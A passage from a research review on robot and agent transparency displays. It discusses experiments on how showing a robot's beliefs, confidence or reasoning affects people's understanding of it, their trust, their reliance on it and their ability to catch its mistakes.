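The improvements with questions and with both aids were statistically significant, but the one with the visual display alone was not. A likely reason is that highlighted blocks show which objects count as captured but leave the viewer to work out the rule, whereas Rosie could state the rule if asked. The comparison is rough because Ramaraj and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each failure and then compared the averages, so the results depend more on a dozen scenarios than on 64 people.

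*Robots that Help Humans Build Better Mental Models of Robots* (Ramaraj, 2021) gives an example in which a teacher correctly tells a robot that a blue block is on a green block, and the robot replies that it doesn't see this. The reply baffles the teacher, who doesn't know that the robot has learned only the terms "small block" and "medium block". Once the robot uses those terms to list what it sees, the teacher understands the problem.

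Even with both aids, people got nearly half of the unclear cases wrong. Ramaraj writes in *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification* that their ideas about the robot were better but still not accurate. People were also overconfident. When they had no help and the terms were unclear, they were wrong about 70% of the time, but their median confidence was 4 out of 5.

In each of these failures, Rosie rejected what the teacher had told it, so the teacher knew that something had gone wrong. The experiment therefore measures how well people diagnose a mistake, but not whether they notice one. Its results would apply to a firefighter who already knows that the map is wrong and is trying to work out whether the robot misread the room, uses "searched" in an unusual sense, or never went in.

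### Watching a robot's plan

Some of the best-known evidence for robot displays concerns plans. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, used a cheap tracked robot called R5 that roamed in search of humans. Its software chose among six "drives", including Roam, Detect Human, Emergency Avoid and Sleep. A monitor lit up the name of each drive as the robot carried it out.

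In one experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, about half of them with the plan display beside it. In another, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes, with the monitor on or off. All of them then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who didn't know which group each answer came from scored its accuracy out of 6.

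With the display, the average score rose from 1.86 to 3.39 out of 6 for the video and from 1.89 to 3.52 for the real robot. These are large gains, given that nobody had explained the display to the participants. But those who saw it still missed more than 40% of the points on average, and some answers were far off. One person with a science or engineering degree thought the robot was mapping the area and might be about to throw something into a bucket. In Bristol, 89% of those who saw the display said they understood what the robot was trying to do, compared with 50% of the others. Some who saw the display may have overestimated their understanding, since their group averaged only 3.52 out of 6.

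Speech seems to work about as well as the visual display. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot say its choices of behaviour aloud, and people's understanding of it improved by a similar amount. Wortham's 2018 thesis, *Using other minds*, reports benefits from both speech and visual displays in a larger international sample.

None of this shows that people would catch R5's mistakes, because there were none to catch. The plan display could reveal some mistakes, though. R5 looks for humans with a sensor that responds to body heat, so a cat would set it off. The display would then light up Detect Human, and a bystander who could see the cat would know that the robot was wrong. But if the sensor missed a person, the robot would keep roaming and the display would keep showing Roam, as it would in an empty room.

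A follow-up measured feelings more thoroughly than understanding. Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in a paper also titled *Improving Robot Transparency*, put R5's plan into a phone app that drew it next to the robot in the camera image. They compared people with and without the app, 45 in all. Asked whether they would trust a robot like this in their home, 17 of 20 people with the app said yes, compared with 11 of 20 without it. Those with the app also rated the robot as more alive, more lively and friendlier. (One passage of the paper assigns the app to the other group, but its results and discussion consistently credit the higher ratings to the app's users.)

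The main hypothesis was that the app would give people a more accurate idea of the robot. Rotsidis and colleagues argue that it did, but they print a selection of free-text answers from both groups without scoring them, so they have no measure of accuracy to compare with the rise in trust. They suggest that people with the app trusted the robot more because they could see that it had no equipment to record them. But one app user whose answer they print thought the robot was "occasionally taking pictures", so the app did not give everyone an accurate idea of its sensors.

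Newer work has moved to ordinary phones without closing this gap. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes an app that draws a robot's destination, route and safety zone over the real scene. Fifty-eight people viewed several scenarios and scored an average of 86.5% on questions about the robot's goal, the obstacles and where it was safe to stand. The university presents this as a significant improvement but mentions no group without the app, so the basis for comparison is unclear. None of the questions was about whether the robot had got anything wrong.

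### Seeing where the robot cannot look

A partner can sometimes predict a robot's errors from the limits of its sensors. Han and Wang tested whether people could do this with their four headset graphics, which mark the edges of a Pepper robot's field of view. The 41 participants built a toy aeroplane and needed four objects from the robot's table. If they thought Pepper could see an object, they asked for it. Otherwise, they said they would fetch it themselves. The researchers never told them whether they were right.

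| Graphic | Correct guesses | Average confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 5.7 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 5.3 |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.2 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 5.6 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 5.9 |

This experiment does include a condition without any aid, and the difference between 66% and 95% is large, but there are two reasons for some caution. Han and Wang tested each percentage against the 50% expected from guessing, not against the condition without graphics. Also, each participant saw either the panels or the table blocks, always after the other three conditions, so the best result comes from about 20 people who had already had some practice.

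Confidence ratings did not differ reliably between conditions. People who were wrong a third of the time felt about as sure as people who were wrong one time in twenty, so a partner who wrongly assumes that the robot can see the whole table will not feel less sure as a result.

The panels were meant to block off the areas that Pepper could not see. Because the headset can only add light to the scene, they looked semi-transparent, and several participants took them for beams coming from the robot's eyes. These participants concluded the opposite of what was intended, that Pepper could see the objects behind the panels but not the ones between them. Blocks standing on the table avoided this problem, although people took longer to interpret them (11.4 seconds, compared with 6.6 for the panels).

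The graphics display a capability rather than a belief, but they still help the partner check the robot's beliefs. If an object is missing from the robot's list and lies outside its view, the partner knows that the omission is not a sign of an error.

### What makes an error findable

Knowing the truth independently seems to matter more than the display. The museum visitors had put the objects on the shelf themselves a minute earlier and could see them while Pepper reported. In the experiment with Rosie, people who shared the robot's vocabulary and could see the blocks found 77.7% of causes with no display, while people who lacked the vocabulary found only 55.5% with every aid available. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a display does not easily make up for knowledge the partner lacks. R5's observers had no independent knowledge of its purpose and came up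 with explanations involving buckets and maps.

Keeping the display in view probably also helps. Visitors to the museum said that with speech alone they had to concentrate harder and might forget or mishear something. Speech worked about as well as a screen for the muttering robot, but its listeners had a different task. When a robot announces what it is doing now, the listener only has to compare one statement with one visible action, whereas when it recites the positions of six objects, she has to remember the first while she checks the sixth.

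The display also has to be able to show the fact in question. Pepper's icons could not show that one object stood behind another. Two participants pointed this out, and the researchers had trouble deciding whether to count it as an error, since the robot had in principle detected the objects. Ramaraj's *Enabling Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* describes lessons that failed mainly because the robot could not explain how it perceived the relations between objects. A teacher who can't find out whether the robot thinks a block is on the table or beside it can't tell whether the robot is wrong.

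Completeness matters most for things the robot has overlooked. When Pepper mentions pliers, the partner looks at the shelf, sees no pliers and has found the error. Nothing prompts her to look for an item the robot has missed, so she has to check every object on the shelf against the display. That is manageable with six objects that she placed herself, but nobody will do it in a storeroom with hundreds of things, most of which the robot has good reason to leave out.

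Language makes this worse. If Pepper names only three of the six objects but gives the right location for each, everything it has said is true, so a person asked "Is this correct?" can reasonably answer yes. The researchers think this is why one participant accepted a description that left out three objects. They expect people to hold a picture to a stricter standard, because a picture of a shelf seems to show everything on it.

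The museum counts do not prove that missing items are harder to notice than false ones. Participants left 2 of the 7 false objects off their forms and at least 7 of the 69 missing ones, which if anything suggests that false objects are harder to notice. But the numbers are small, both people who didn't report a false object showed signs of having noticed it, and omissions were unusually easy to spot for participants who knew all six objects by heart. To settle the question, an experiment would need to plant equal numbers of false and missing items among objects that the partner had not arranged.

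Designers can make a robot's omissions easier to notice by having it state what it did not find. Pepper reported whatever its detector recognised and did not look for six particular objects. With a list of the six, it could have added "I did not find the wood glue", and the participant could have checked this with one glance at the shelf. The grey tint on the firefighter's map works similarly, as long as grey means only "searched and found nobody". If the storeroom is grey and the firefighter hears a voice behind its door, they can tell that the map is wrong. This works only for places and objects already on the robot's list. If its floor plan leaves out a cellar, the map cannot show the cellar in grey, and the firefighter has to know about it from another source.

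## Do people decide better when they see the agent's beliefs as well as its advice?

Visitors to the museum could catch Pepper's errors because they could see the shelf. Many partners cannot check an agent this way. Someone clearing mines cannot see into a closed box, and a soldier outside a building doesn't know who is inside. They have to decide how far to follow an agent whose sensors detect what they cannot see.

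Tabrez and colleagues distinguish two ways to help a human partner. *Prescriptive guidance* recommends actions, such as "go north, then open the box". *Descriptive guidance* shows what the agent believes and leaves the choice of action to the person. Advice is quicker to use, but seeing the agent's beliefs might help the person tell which pieces of advice rest on weak evidence.

### Arrows, a heatmap or both

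In the mine game, participants wore a headset and walked over a grid of virtual boxes, one square per turn. They could open the box on their square. If they left a mined square without opening its box, the mine went off, which counted against their score but did not end the game. The simulated drone flew over three squares each turn.

After every turn, the software solved two planning problems with the same grid of probabilities. The first was where the drone should fly. If *p* is the probability of a mine in a square, the drone's reward for going there rises with

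0.5 − |0.5 − *p*|

This term is largest at 50%, where a scan removes the most uncertainty, and zero where the drone has no uncertainty left. A second term rewards distance from the person, so that the drone and the person cover more ground together.

The other problem was deciding what the person should do. The software rewarded moves towards likely mines and penalised taking time or walking away from a mine. It drew the best route to the next box worth opening as arrows on the floor. New readings could change this route abruptly, so someone standing between two squares suspected of holding mines might take one step and then see the arrows point back the way they had come.

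In a 2022 study, 19 people played one round with the arrows, one with the heatmap and one with both. They then ranked the three by trust. The table shows the average ranks, where 3 is the most trusted.

| Guidance | Total time | Time per move | Rank for trust | Moves that followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 253 s | 8.6 s | 1.32 | 83% |
| Heatmap | 297 s | 10.4 s | 2.16 | (no advice) |
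| Both | 237 s | 8.7 s | 2.52 | 78% |

People finished significantly faster with both the arrows and the heatmap than with the heatmap alone, and 11 of the 19 would have chosen both for a fourth round. But everyone played the combined round last, because Tabrez and colleagues wanted them to know each form of guidance first. Practice from the two earlier rounds could explain why people were 16 seconds faster than with the arrows alone, and part of why they were 60 seconds faster than with the heatmap alone.

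The comparison between the arrows and the heatmap is more reliable because the researchers balanced the order of those two rounds. People moved faster with the arrows but trusted the heatmap more. Several found it stressful when the arrows changed direction, and one complained that "you couldn't see why the system was changing its mind".

Tabrez and colleagues expected people to depart from the advice more often once they could see the heatmap. The drop from 83% to 78% is consistent with this but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). They also found that people who departed from the arrows more often needed more moves to finish when they had only the arrows (a correlation of −0.49), but not when they also had the heatmap (−0.11). They suggest that the heatmap made departures better informed. That may be true, but with fewer than 20 people, the difference between the correlations could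 easily be due to chance.

### Did the heatmap moderate trust?

According to the paper, some participants trusted the arrows too much and others too little, and the heatmap moved people towards a level of trust in between. This result would be important, but the paper gives no statistic for it. It reports average compliance in each condition, which doesn't show how much participants differed from one another.

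Calibrated trust requires people to reject wrong advice more often than right advice, so a moderate level of trust is not enough. Suppose the drone's advice is wrong one time in five, and someone follows 80% of it at random. Her reliance matches the drone's reliability, but she still follows 80% of the bad advice. Tabrez and colleagues measured moves, time and compliance, but did not report how often people rejected a bad recommendation or set off a mine.

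The game also gave people little reason to disagree with the drone. A planner of this kind recommends the action *a* with the highest expected value,

Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *a*)

where *b*(*s*) is the probability the agent assigns to each possible state *s* of the world, and *U*(*s*, *a*) is how good the action would be in that state. If the partner accepts these probabilities and values, and knows nothing else, she cannot expect to do better by departing from the advice. She needs a reason such as evidence of her own, different priorities, or a suspicion that the probabilities or the planning are wrong.

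Participants had no evidence of their own, because the boxes were closed. The probabilities were not misleading, because the drone's errors came only from random sensor noise and the researchers never planted a false belief, for example with a bottle cap that set off the sensor every time. The remaining reasons to depart from the drone's advice were its planning, which sometimes sent people back and forth, and people's own caution. Many of the departures were overly cautious decisions to open a box, especially early in a round.

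### A scout robot that reports how sure it is

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) analysed data from 140 participants, recruited online, who each searched a simulated town with a scout robot whose advice was sometimes badly wrong. The robot scanned every building with a chemical-weapons sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared it safe or dangerous. The participant could enter with or without protective gear. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and as long to take off, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died, and the team had to restart the search of the town.

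About half of the participants had a robot that was always right. The others had one with a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so about one in six of its assessments was wrong. Some robots gave only a verdict ("I think the place is safe"). Some also stated their confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), and others listed what each sensor had or had not detected. The software generated both kinds of explanation from the probabilistic model that the robot used to decide.

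The results for the faulty robot were as follows.

| | Verdict only | With confidence | With observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Advice followed | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Missions completed | 52% | 97% | 94% |

Someone who always obeyed this robot would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only its verdict did worse. They had learned that the robot made mistakes but couldn't tell when, so they rejected a good deal of sound advice. Both explanations significantly improved decisions, with no significant difference between the two. With the perfect robot, explanations had no significant effect on any measure.

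The trust scores are harder to interpret. Among people who heard confidence figures, average trust was almost the same for the robot that was wrong one time in six (6.15) as for the one that was never wrong (6.18). Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations raised trust in the faulty robot by making it more useful, which is plausible. If so, a high score could reflect people's sense that they could work with the robot as much as a belief that it was usually right.

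### More trust, less obedience

*Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with 61 students at a US military school. Each student carried out eight missions of 15 buildings, and the robot misjudged three buildings in every mission. It gave confidence figures in half of the missions. The penalty for entering a dangerous building without gear was now three minutes.

| | Verdict only | With confidence |
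|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Advice followed | 89% | 79% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85% |
| Felt they understood the robot (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Named the faulty part correctly | 41% | 28% |

People trusted the robot more but obeyed it less when they saw the confidence figures. An experimenter would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the display made people more trusting, depending on whether they measured only trust or only compliance.

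These averages also give a rough estimate of how well people caught the robot's errors. Let *x* be the share of all decisions in which they rejected wrong advice, and *y* the share in which they rejected right advice. With confidence figures,

*x* + *y* = 1 − 0.789 (all rejections)

0.80 − *y* + *x* = 0.851 (all correct decisions)

so *x* is about 0.13 and *y* about 0.08. In every 100 decisions, people rejected 13 of the 20 wrong pieces of advice (a hit rate of 65%) and 8 of the 80 right ones (a false-alarm rate of 10%). The same calculation for the missions without confidence figures gives almost no hits and a false-alarm rate of about 14%. It assumes that everyone encountered errors at the planned rate, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the difference in hits is very large. Of the experiments described so far, this is the clearest evidence that showing part of an agent's belief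 state can help people reject its mistakes.

People who saw the robot's confidence figures felt that they understood it better, but fewer of them than of the others could say which part needed repair. The researchers suggest that people without the figures had to work out what was wrong with the robot, while those with them could go by the number. The 2016 experiment did not test whether people could identify the faulty part, but Wang and colleagues expected explanations that listed observations to be better for diagnosis. If the camera reports nobody and the microphone reports a hostile conversation, the partner can suspect the camera, whereas "63% confident" doesn't show which sensor is at fault.

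### Why a figure of 63% was useful

Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, examined decisions building by building, apparently from the same experiment. The second mission shows how the confidence figure worked. The last column gives the chance of danger that each figure implies.

| Buildings | What was inside | Robot's verdict | Confidence | Implied chance of danger |
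|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A chemical or similar weapon | Unsafe | 86% | 86% |
| 6, 8 and 15 | Gunmen | Safe | 63% | 37% |
| The other 11 | No threat | Safe | 96–97% | 3–4% |

The robot was less sure about the gunmen because its sensors disagreed. The camera had missed them, but the microphone still worked. A partner who ignored the robot whenever its confidence was below 80% would therefore have made every decision correctly. Depending on the version of the robot, between 22 and 32 of about 62 people made all 15 decisions correctly when they had confidence figures. Nobody did so without the figures, and most people in that group either followed every verdict or never put on the gear.

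The 80% rule also follows from the time penalties in the game. Putting the gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds in total, and an injury added 180 seconds. At a 37% chance of danger, entering without gear loses an average of 67 seconds, so the gear is worth wearing. The two options lose the same amount of time on average when the chance of danger is 40/180, or 22%, which corresponds to a robot that is 78% confident that the building is safe.

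The robot could have done this calculation itself. Its belief justified wearing the gear in all three buildings with gunmen, but the verdict "safe" left that out. The confidence figure restored the missing information, much as a heatmap shows what a marker with a 50% threshold hides. If the robot had advised its partner to wear the gear whenever the chance of danger exceeded 22%, she could have followed the advice blindly and been safe. Part of the display's benefit therefore came from making up for poor advice.

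A common mistake among some people was to ignore the robot whenever its confidence was below 90%. This worked for the gunmen, but in building 2 it meant going in without protection after the robot had called the building unsafe with 86% confidence. The figure was the robot's confidence in its verdict, so a low number was a reason for caution after "safe" but not after "unsafe". Always showing the probability of danger instead (86%, 37%, 3%) would probably have prevented this mistake.

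Practice helped: nine people made all or nearly all of their decisions correctly in the first mission, compared with 16 to 19 in each of the last four. They may have learned from experience what a 63% chance of safety meant for this robot. Taken literally, it means that about five in eight such buildings are safe, but in the second mission all of them were dangerous. A firefighter on her first search with a new robot would not have had that practice.

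### Appearance and apologies

In 2018, Wang and colleagues also varied two features unrelated to the robot's beliefs, one of which was its appearance. Half of the robots looked like a dog with ears and a nose, and half like a machine on wheels. After the first mission, people trusted the dog less than the machine (3.58 compared with 4.39 out of 7), although the researchers had expected the opposite. From the second mission on, the difference was no longer significant. Appearance had no significant effect on compliance or on correct decisions.

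The other feature was how the robot responded to an error. Half of the robots admitted the mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This apology had no significant effect overall. When the robot gave no confidence figures, the apology raised trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13, a difference of borderline significance. When it gave them, trust stayed at about 5.1 with or without an apology.

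The promise was also empty, because students worked with a supposedly new robot in every mission and never saw any improvement. Pynadath and colleagues found three students who made no errors with the robots that gave confidence figures but no apology, and did make errors with those that apologised. Three people are too few to support a conclusion, but the researchers advise against promising improvement unless the robot can learn. An apology would have to include something about the cause, such as "my camera missed two men in poor light", to help with the next building.

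### Trusting a swarm because it is reliable or because it is transparent

A person can trust an agent because it has usually been right or because she can see what it is doing, and these two kinds of trust may affect her decisions differently. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass test the theory that an agent's reliability affects how much people trust it, which in turn affects how much they rely on it. They note that earlier experiments on this theory contradict each other.

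In another experiment, Hussein and colleagues had 32 people work with a simulated swarm of drones and varied the swarm's reliability and transparency. According to the summary in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022), trust that came from reliability was associated with more reliance on the swarm and fewer rejections, including fewer correct ones.

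That pattern suggests that people were more willing to accept recommendations in general, not necessarily that they were worse at telling good ones from bad. This willingness may even be sensible, although it lets rare errors through. If a swarm is wrong only one time in fifty, checking every recommendation closely takes more effort for each error caught than if it is wrong one time in five.

Trust that came from transparency, by contrast, was correlated with more correct rejections. This fits the scout robot study, where people who saw confidence figures trusted the robot more and rejected more of its wrong advice. But the correlation may arise because attentive people both got more out of the display and caught more errors.

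One objection to showing beliefs is that they give a busy partner more to think about, but Eloy and colleagues found no sign that an agent's explanations made a task more mentally demanding. In their experiment, 19 pairs of students placed crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver with the agent's help. The agent's transparency and reliability both affected how much the students trusted it. Short explanations may be easy to absorb, whereas the heatmap of 45 squares did slow people down.

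### When should a robot justify its advice?

People in the mine game wanted an explanation mainly when the arrows suddenly changed. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), built a method around this observation. Their robot justifies its advice only when the advice is likely to surprise the person. The value of a justification is

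*V* = max(α*D*, β*T*, γ*D* + κ*T*)

*D* is the difference between the reward the robot expects from its new advice and the reward the person expects from their own plan. *T* measures how far the two routes differ, with differences close to the person counting for more. The designer sets the four weights and a penalty *C* for interrupting, and the robot gives a justification when *V* exceeds *C*.

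Ten graduate students in robotics and related fields watched recorded games and rated how useful a justification would be at various moments, on a scale from 1 to 5. Moments chosen by this method scored 4.16, compared with 2.74 for justifying every fourth turn and 2.34 for justifying every turn. The students rated usefulness as spectators, so the result does not show that good timing leads to better decisions.

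A weakness of the method is that the robot can't observe the person's plan, so it assumes that the person still intends to follow its last advice. Suppose the firefighter hears the voice and decides to enter the storeroom, while the robot still advises going to the stairs. The robot calculates that both *D* and *T* are zero and gives no justification, although it and the firefighter now disagree completely.

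Luebbers and colleagues also tested what a justification should contain. In an online treasure hunt, 91 people moved through a maze while drones scanned it and recommended where to dig. Everyone saw the recommended route. When it changed, some also saw the drones' beliefs, shown as a map of the probabilities before and after the change. Others read the predicted outcome, such as how many moves the new and old routes would take to reach a treasure. A control group got no justification.

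| | Predicted outcome | Belief map | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Time per move | 1.35 s | 2.06 s | 1.90 s |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

The people who read predicted outcomes found the most treasure and trusted the drones least. People who saw the belief map trusted the drones significantly more than the first group did, but did not find significantly more treasure than people who got no justification.

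The drones were good at finding treasure, so people did well by following them (the correlation between following and finding was 0.77). A predicted outcome persuades people to follow because it leaves them little to question. Luebbers and colleagues recognise that this would do harm if the advice were bad, so they recommend predicted outcomes for competent robots, and belief maps for less competent robots or more expert partners. Their data support the first recommendation, but the second is an extrapolation, since they didn't test people with bad drones.

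They also sketch a headset display that switches between the two automatically, showing predicted outcomes where the drone is confident and the heatmap where it is not. This would suit the scout robot, whose confidence fell when it was wrong, but it would be a bad choice for the storeroom. The search robot is confident that the room is empty, so the firefighter would get the more persuasive message and lose the map she could have checked.

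*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) compares types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Measuring all of these in one experiment makes sense because trust and performance diverged widely in the treasure hunt.

### What the partner can add

The scout robot's confidence figure helped because the verdict alone didn't show the robot's uncertainty, which people could act on. In the mine game and the treasure hunt, the recommended route already took the probabilities into account. Seeing the probabilities could make people feel better informed, but it gave them little basis for choosing a better route.

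A displayed belief should be most valuable when the partner has evidence the agent lacks, but none of these experiments tested that case. Suppose the robot advises the firefighter to skip the storeroom, and she then hears a sound that is 20 times as likely if a survivor is inside as if the room is empty. If the tablet shows an 8% chance of a survivor, the Bayes calculation used for the mine grid raises it to 63%, and she should go in. If the tablet shows 0.1%, the same sound raises the chance only to 2%, and the stairs may be the better choice. The robot's advice is the same in both cases, so without the number she cannot tell whether the sound should change her decision.

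She also has to know how the robot arrived at the number. If it got to 0.1% by treating three looks from the same doorway as independent, the figure is far too low, and she would walk past a survivor she had heard even though she did the calculation correctly.

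## When does a display make people trust an agent too much?

The number on the firefighter's tablet helps her only if she still stops to think about the room. A display may lead people to check the agent less often, so they can catch fewer mistakes overall even though they have become better at spotting them when they do check.

In this invented example, a robot wrongly marks 100 occupied rooms as empty over many searches. Without a display, firefighters look into 60 of these rooms and catch 30 errors, because smoke and rubble hide the survivor half the time. They then get tablets that show which corners of each room the camera could not reach. Knowing where to search, they now find the survivor in 80% of the rooms they look into. But the display also makes the robot look thorough, so they look into only 30 of the 100 rooms and catch 24 errors.

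Errors caught = share of errors inspected × share found on inspection

Without the display: 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

With the display: 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

The firefighters now catch more of the agent's errors in the rooms they inspect, but fewer overall because they inspect fewer rooms. To catch as many as before, they would have to inspect 37.5% of the rooms. A researcher who took them to every room would miss this problem, because she would see only that the share of errors they catch when they look had risen from 50% to 80%.

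The calculation assumes that they choose rooms without regard to where the errors are. If the display draws them to doubtful rooms, the 30% they inspect might contain half of the errors, and they would catch 40. The scout robot's confidence figures had this effect because they were low for the buildings it had misjudged. In the storeroom case, however, the robot is wrong and confident, so the firefighter is most likely to skip the rooms that need a second look.

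### Automation bias and complacency

The worry that people will trust a machine too much is older than belief displays. Mehrotra and colleagues trace it to the 1980s, when early studies of computer decision aids found that people tended to follow advice even when it was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. Researchers called this *automation bias* or *automation-induced complacency*. The terms overlap, but complacency usually refers to failing to monitor or check, and automation bias to siding with the machine's advice. A firefighter is complacent if she walks past the grey storeroom without listening, and shows automation bias if she hears the voice but dismisses it because of the map.

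Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, name three conditions that encourage complacency: an inexperienced operator, a high workload and a consistently reliable system. The last condition poses a problem for engineers, which Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe as an "automation conundrum": better automation makes its supervisor less likely to notice critical information and step in.

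Telling people more about a system doesn't necessarily change what they do. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

### A convoy, with and without reasons

Wright and colleagues tested whether giving an agent's reasons reduces complacency. In their RoboLeader experiment, adding the age of a fog report cancelled the benefit of giving a reason. They also reported results on trust and false alarms.

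Sixty people, recruited through a university in Florida, each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles on three half-hour missions. Six times per mission, RoboLeader suggested leaving the planned route to avoid a danger, and the participant accepted or rejected the suggestion. Two of the six suggestions were wrong, for example because the danger had passed. Messages from a commander contained all the information participants needed to recognise the wrong suggestions, but they had to read these messages while also watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions about the situation.

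One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. The second also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and the third saw the reason and how many hours ago the report had arrived. The map in this experiment showed dangers only on the current route. A second experiment, with 60 other people, also showed those on the proposed alternative. RoboLeader also gave longer reasons, listing every danger and how much weight it had given each.

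The table converts the average counts into percentages. Trust is the total of 12 questionnaire items, so it can range from 12 to 84.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| Trust | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 17% | 15% | 25% |
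| Right suggestions rejected | 31% | 32% | 26% |
| Trust | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, giving a reason cut the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 54% to 19%, a significant difference, while the false-alarm rate hardly changed. *d′*, a measure of how well people tell wrong suggestions from right ones, rose from about 1.4 to 2.2 when calculated from these averages. Adding the time lowered it to about 1.7.

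The group that caught the most errors also trusted RoboLeader least, although the difference in trust was significant only against the group that saw the time. RoboLeader was wrong in a third of cases, so this low trust was roughly calibrated. A designer who tested the three versions by questionnaire alone would have picked the one that showed the time.

Situation awareness scores would also have misled the designer. People who saw the time scored significantly better on questions about their surroundings than people who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues suspect that those who saw the time paid more attention to their surroundings and less to the route.

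In the second experiment, reasons made no significant difference to errors or trust. The group given no reasons accepted only 17% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 54% in the first experiment, and Wright and colleagues conclude from this that people who know enough about their surroundings are less complacent even without reasons. But that group also rejected 31% of the right suggestions, compared with 7% in the first experiment. Its *d′* is about 1.5, almost the same as in the first experiment. The larger map seems to have made people more willing to reject suggestions without making them much better at telling right ones from wrong ones. They made about 13 correct decisions out of 18, while someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12.

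The experiments can only be compared roughly, because they used different people and because weighing the dangers on two routes is harder than checking whether one danger has passed.

### More trust in a squad robot

The agent failed in both convoy experiments. In an earlier US Army experiment, reported in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students only watched a simulated ground robot that travelled with infantry. The first display showed the condition of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second added map areas where the robot might meet shelling, jamming or rough terrain, or find helpful conditions. The third also showed the robot's expected condition at the end of the route and how certain the information about each area was.

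Trust in the robot rose only in the group with the second display, from 57.2 to 60.7 on a scale from 11 to 77. According to the summary of the experiment, situation awareness did not differ between the displays. These results suggest, but do not prove, that a display can raise trust without improving understanding.

The evidence is weaker than that. Each group had 15 people, and a second trust questionnaire, given before and after the task, showed no such effect. The third display contained everything in the second and more, yet trust fell slightly in the group that saw it. The finding on awareness is also less clear than the summary suggests, because an overall statistical test showed a difference but no two groups differed significantly.

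That test covered only questions that people could answer from any of the three displays. When asked which hazard the robot had last passed through, people with the first display scored 37%, and the other two groups scored about 80%. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the comparison because the first display didn't show hazards. That was fair to the first group, but it left out something people did learn from the second display.

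### When people see the robot fail

The last study in the squad robot project, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani's *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), tested whether showing more of a robot's reasoning changes how people respond when it is unreliable. The US Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the set-up. Participants watched soldiers and a robot move through a simulated training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood a situation and did the wrong thing. It always gave a reason for its action and the expected outcome, and in some trials it also showed the logic behind its decision.

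People who saw the robot make a mistake trusted it less than people who never saw one, however much of its reasoning it showed. They kept rating it as less reliable even when it made no further errors. Their ratings slowly recovered, but they remained less sure of their own assessments until the end. They also found the robot less likeable and less intelligent. Showing the robot's deeper logic raised trust only in how it collected and filtered information.

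This is some reassurance that a good display won't make people forgive every error. But viewers could easily see the robot's errors because they could compare it with the soldiers, who responded correctly. The firefighter has no such comparison when she walks past the storeroom in silence, so she never learns that the robot was wrong and the error cannot lower her trust.

### What 17 experiments found

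Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, published up to January 2021, on showing people an agent's inner workings. About half used the SAT model to decide what to show. The results are mildly encouraging.

- **Situation awareness:** nine studies measured it. Five found an improvement, though in two of these it depended on the experiment or on the method of measurement. The other four found no effect.
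- **Mental workload:** it rose in two studies and fell in four. The rest of those that measured it found no difference.
- **Performance:** three studies found that people accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones. Others found no change in the accuracy of decisions, and none found a decline. Response times went both ways.

These counts are limited evidence about overtrust. In six of the 17 studies, participants only watched the agent and could not accept, reject or correct anything. The review does not count the studies in which the agent made mistakes, but the US Army Research Laboratory states that research had largely used agents that never did. A minority of experiments did use unreliable agents. RoboLeader gave wrong suggestions a third of the time, and the scout robot misjudged one building in five. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani therefore overstate the gap when they say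 that nobody had yet examined how transparency affects people's performance when an agent is unreliable.

Also, most participants were students or other people without relevant expertise. Only four studies used experts, and two of those counted ordinary drivers as experts on cars. The other two measured how much people checked.

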